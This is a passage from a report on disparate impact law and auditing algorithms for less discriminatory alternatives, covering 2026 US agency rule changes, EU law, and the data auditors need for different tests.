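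In housing, disparate impact has firmer support because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act includes it. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the details to the courts, and in August it proposed similar changes to its rules for recipients of HUD funding. Neither proposal would overturn the 2015 decision, but deleting the regulations would remove HUD's statement of who has to prove that an alternative exists. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) notes that courts already differ on this last step. Despite that title, HUD had only proposed the change.

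Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment discrimination statute in 1991, so an agency can't repeal it, but the EEOC can still withdraw its guidance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones from 1978 that tell employers to look for alternatives.

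The changes go furthest for organisations that receive federal funds, such as hospitals and schools. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, individuals cannot bring disparate impact claims under the relevant law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, so enforcement depended on agencies. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department rescinded its rule in July 2026. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services has done the same. Auerbach and colleagues had suggested that the health department could use their test to investigate hospital algorithms.

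Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. Black and colleagues had hoped the commission would write a rule requiring firms to search for alternatives.

States can still act against discrimination. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in areas including lending, housing and employment. Some states have addressed algorithms specifically. Laufer and colleagues cite New Jersey's 2025 guidance on algorithmic discrimination and a 2024 letter from New York's financial regulator to insurers among statements in which officials tell firms to search for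 less discriminatory alternatives.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mainly concerns the system that a company builds and uses. Liu and colleagues cite its requirements for high-risk systems, which include technical documentation, logging, and appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. A company can address these by testing one model, and none of them requires it to compare that model with equally accurate alternatives.

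EU equality law comes closer to the last step of the American test. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Evidence that a model with less disparity would work equally well is relevant to whether the original was necessary, although the directive doesn't prescribe a statistical test or a search for such a model.

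### Access to data and models

An outside auditor can measure a deployed model's selection rates without seeing the model. Evidence about alternatives takes much more access.

| Audit | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | Decisions and group membership for all applicants |
| Equal opportunity gap | The same, plus true outcomes, including for people the firm rejected |
| Auerbach and colleagues' test | Features, group, outcome and the current algorithm's prediction for a sample of people, plus a definition of the permitted algorithms |
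| Liu and Molinari's test | Features, group and outcome for a sample, plus the current algorithm's errors in each group |
| Liu and colleagues' tests | Features, group and past decisions for everyone in a sample, with outcomes only where known |
| A search like the Upstart monitor's | Training data, group membership, the firm's performance measure and the ability to retrain the model |

Timing also affects what an auditor can measure. Selection rates are available as soon as a firm starts using a model, but Laufer and colleagues note that loan outcomes can take years to appear. A plaintiff usually has to obtain the features and development data through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand evidence from the other. To reach discovery, the plaintiff needs some evidence of a disparity, which may depend on data the firm holds.

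Even a lender may have to infer its borrowers' race or sex, because Regulation B limits the collection of certain protected information about them. Errors in those guesses will distort the measured disparity. Public data on small-business lending will also be less detailed. On May 1, 2026, the CFPB dropped pricing and denial reasons from the data that lenders must report and exempted merchant cash advances, agricultural loans and small transactions from reporting.
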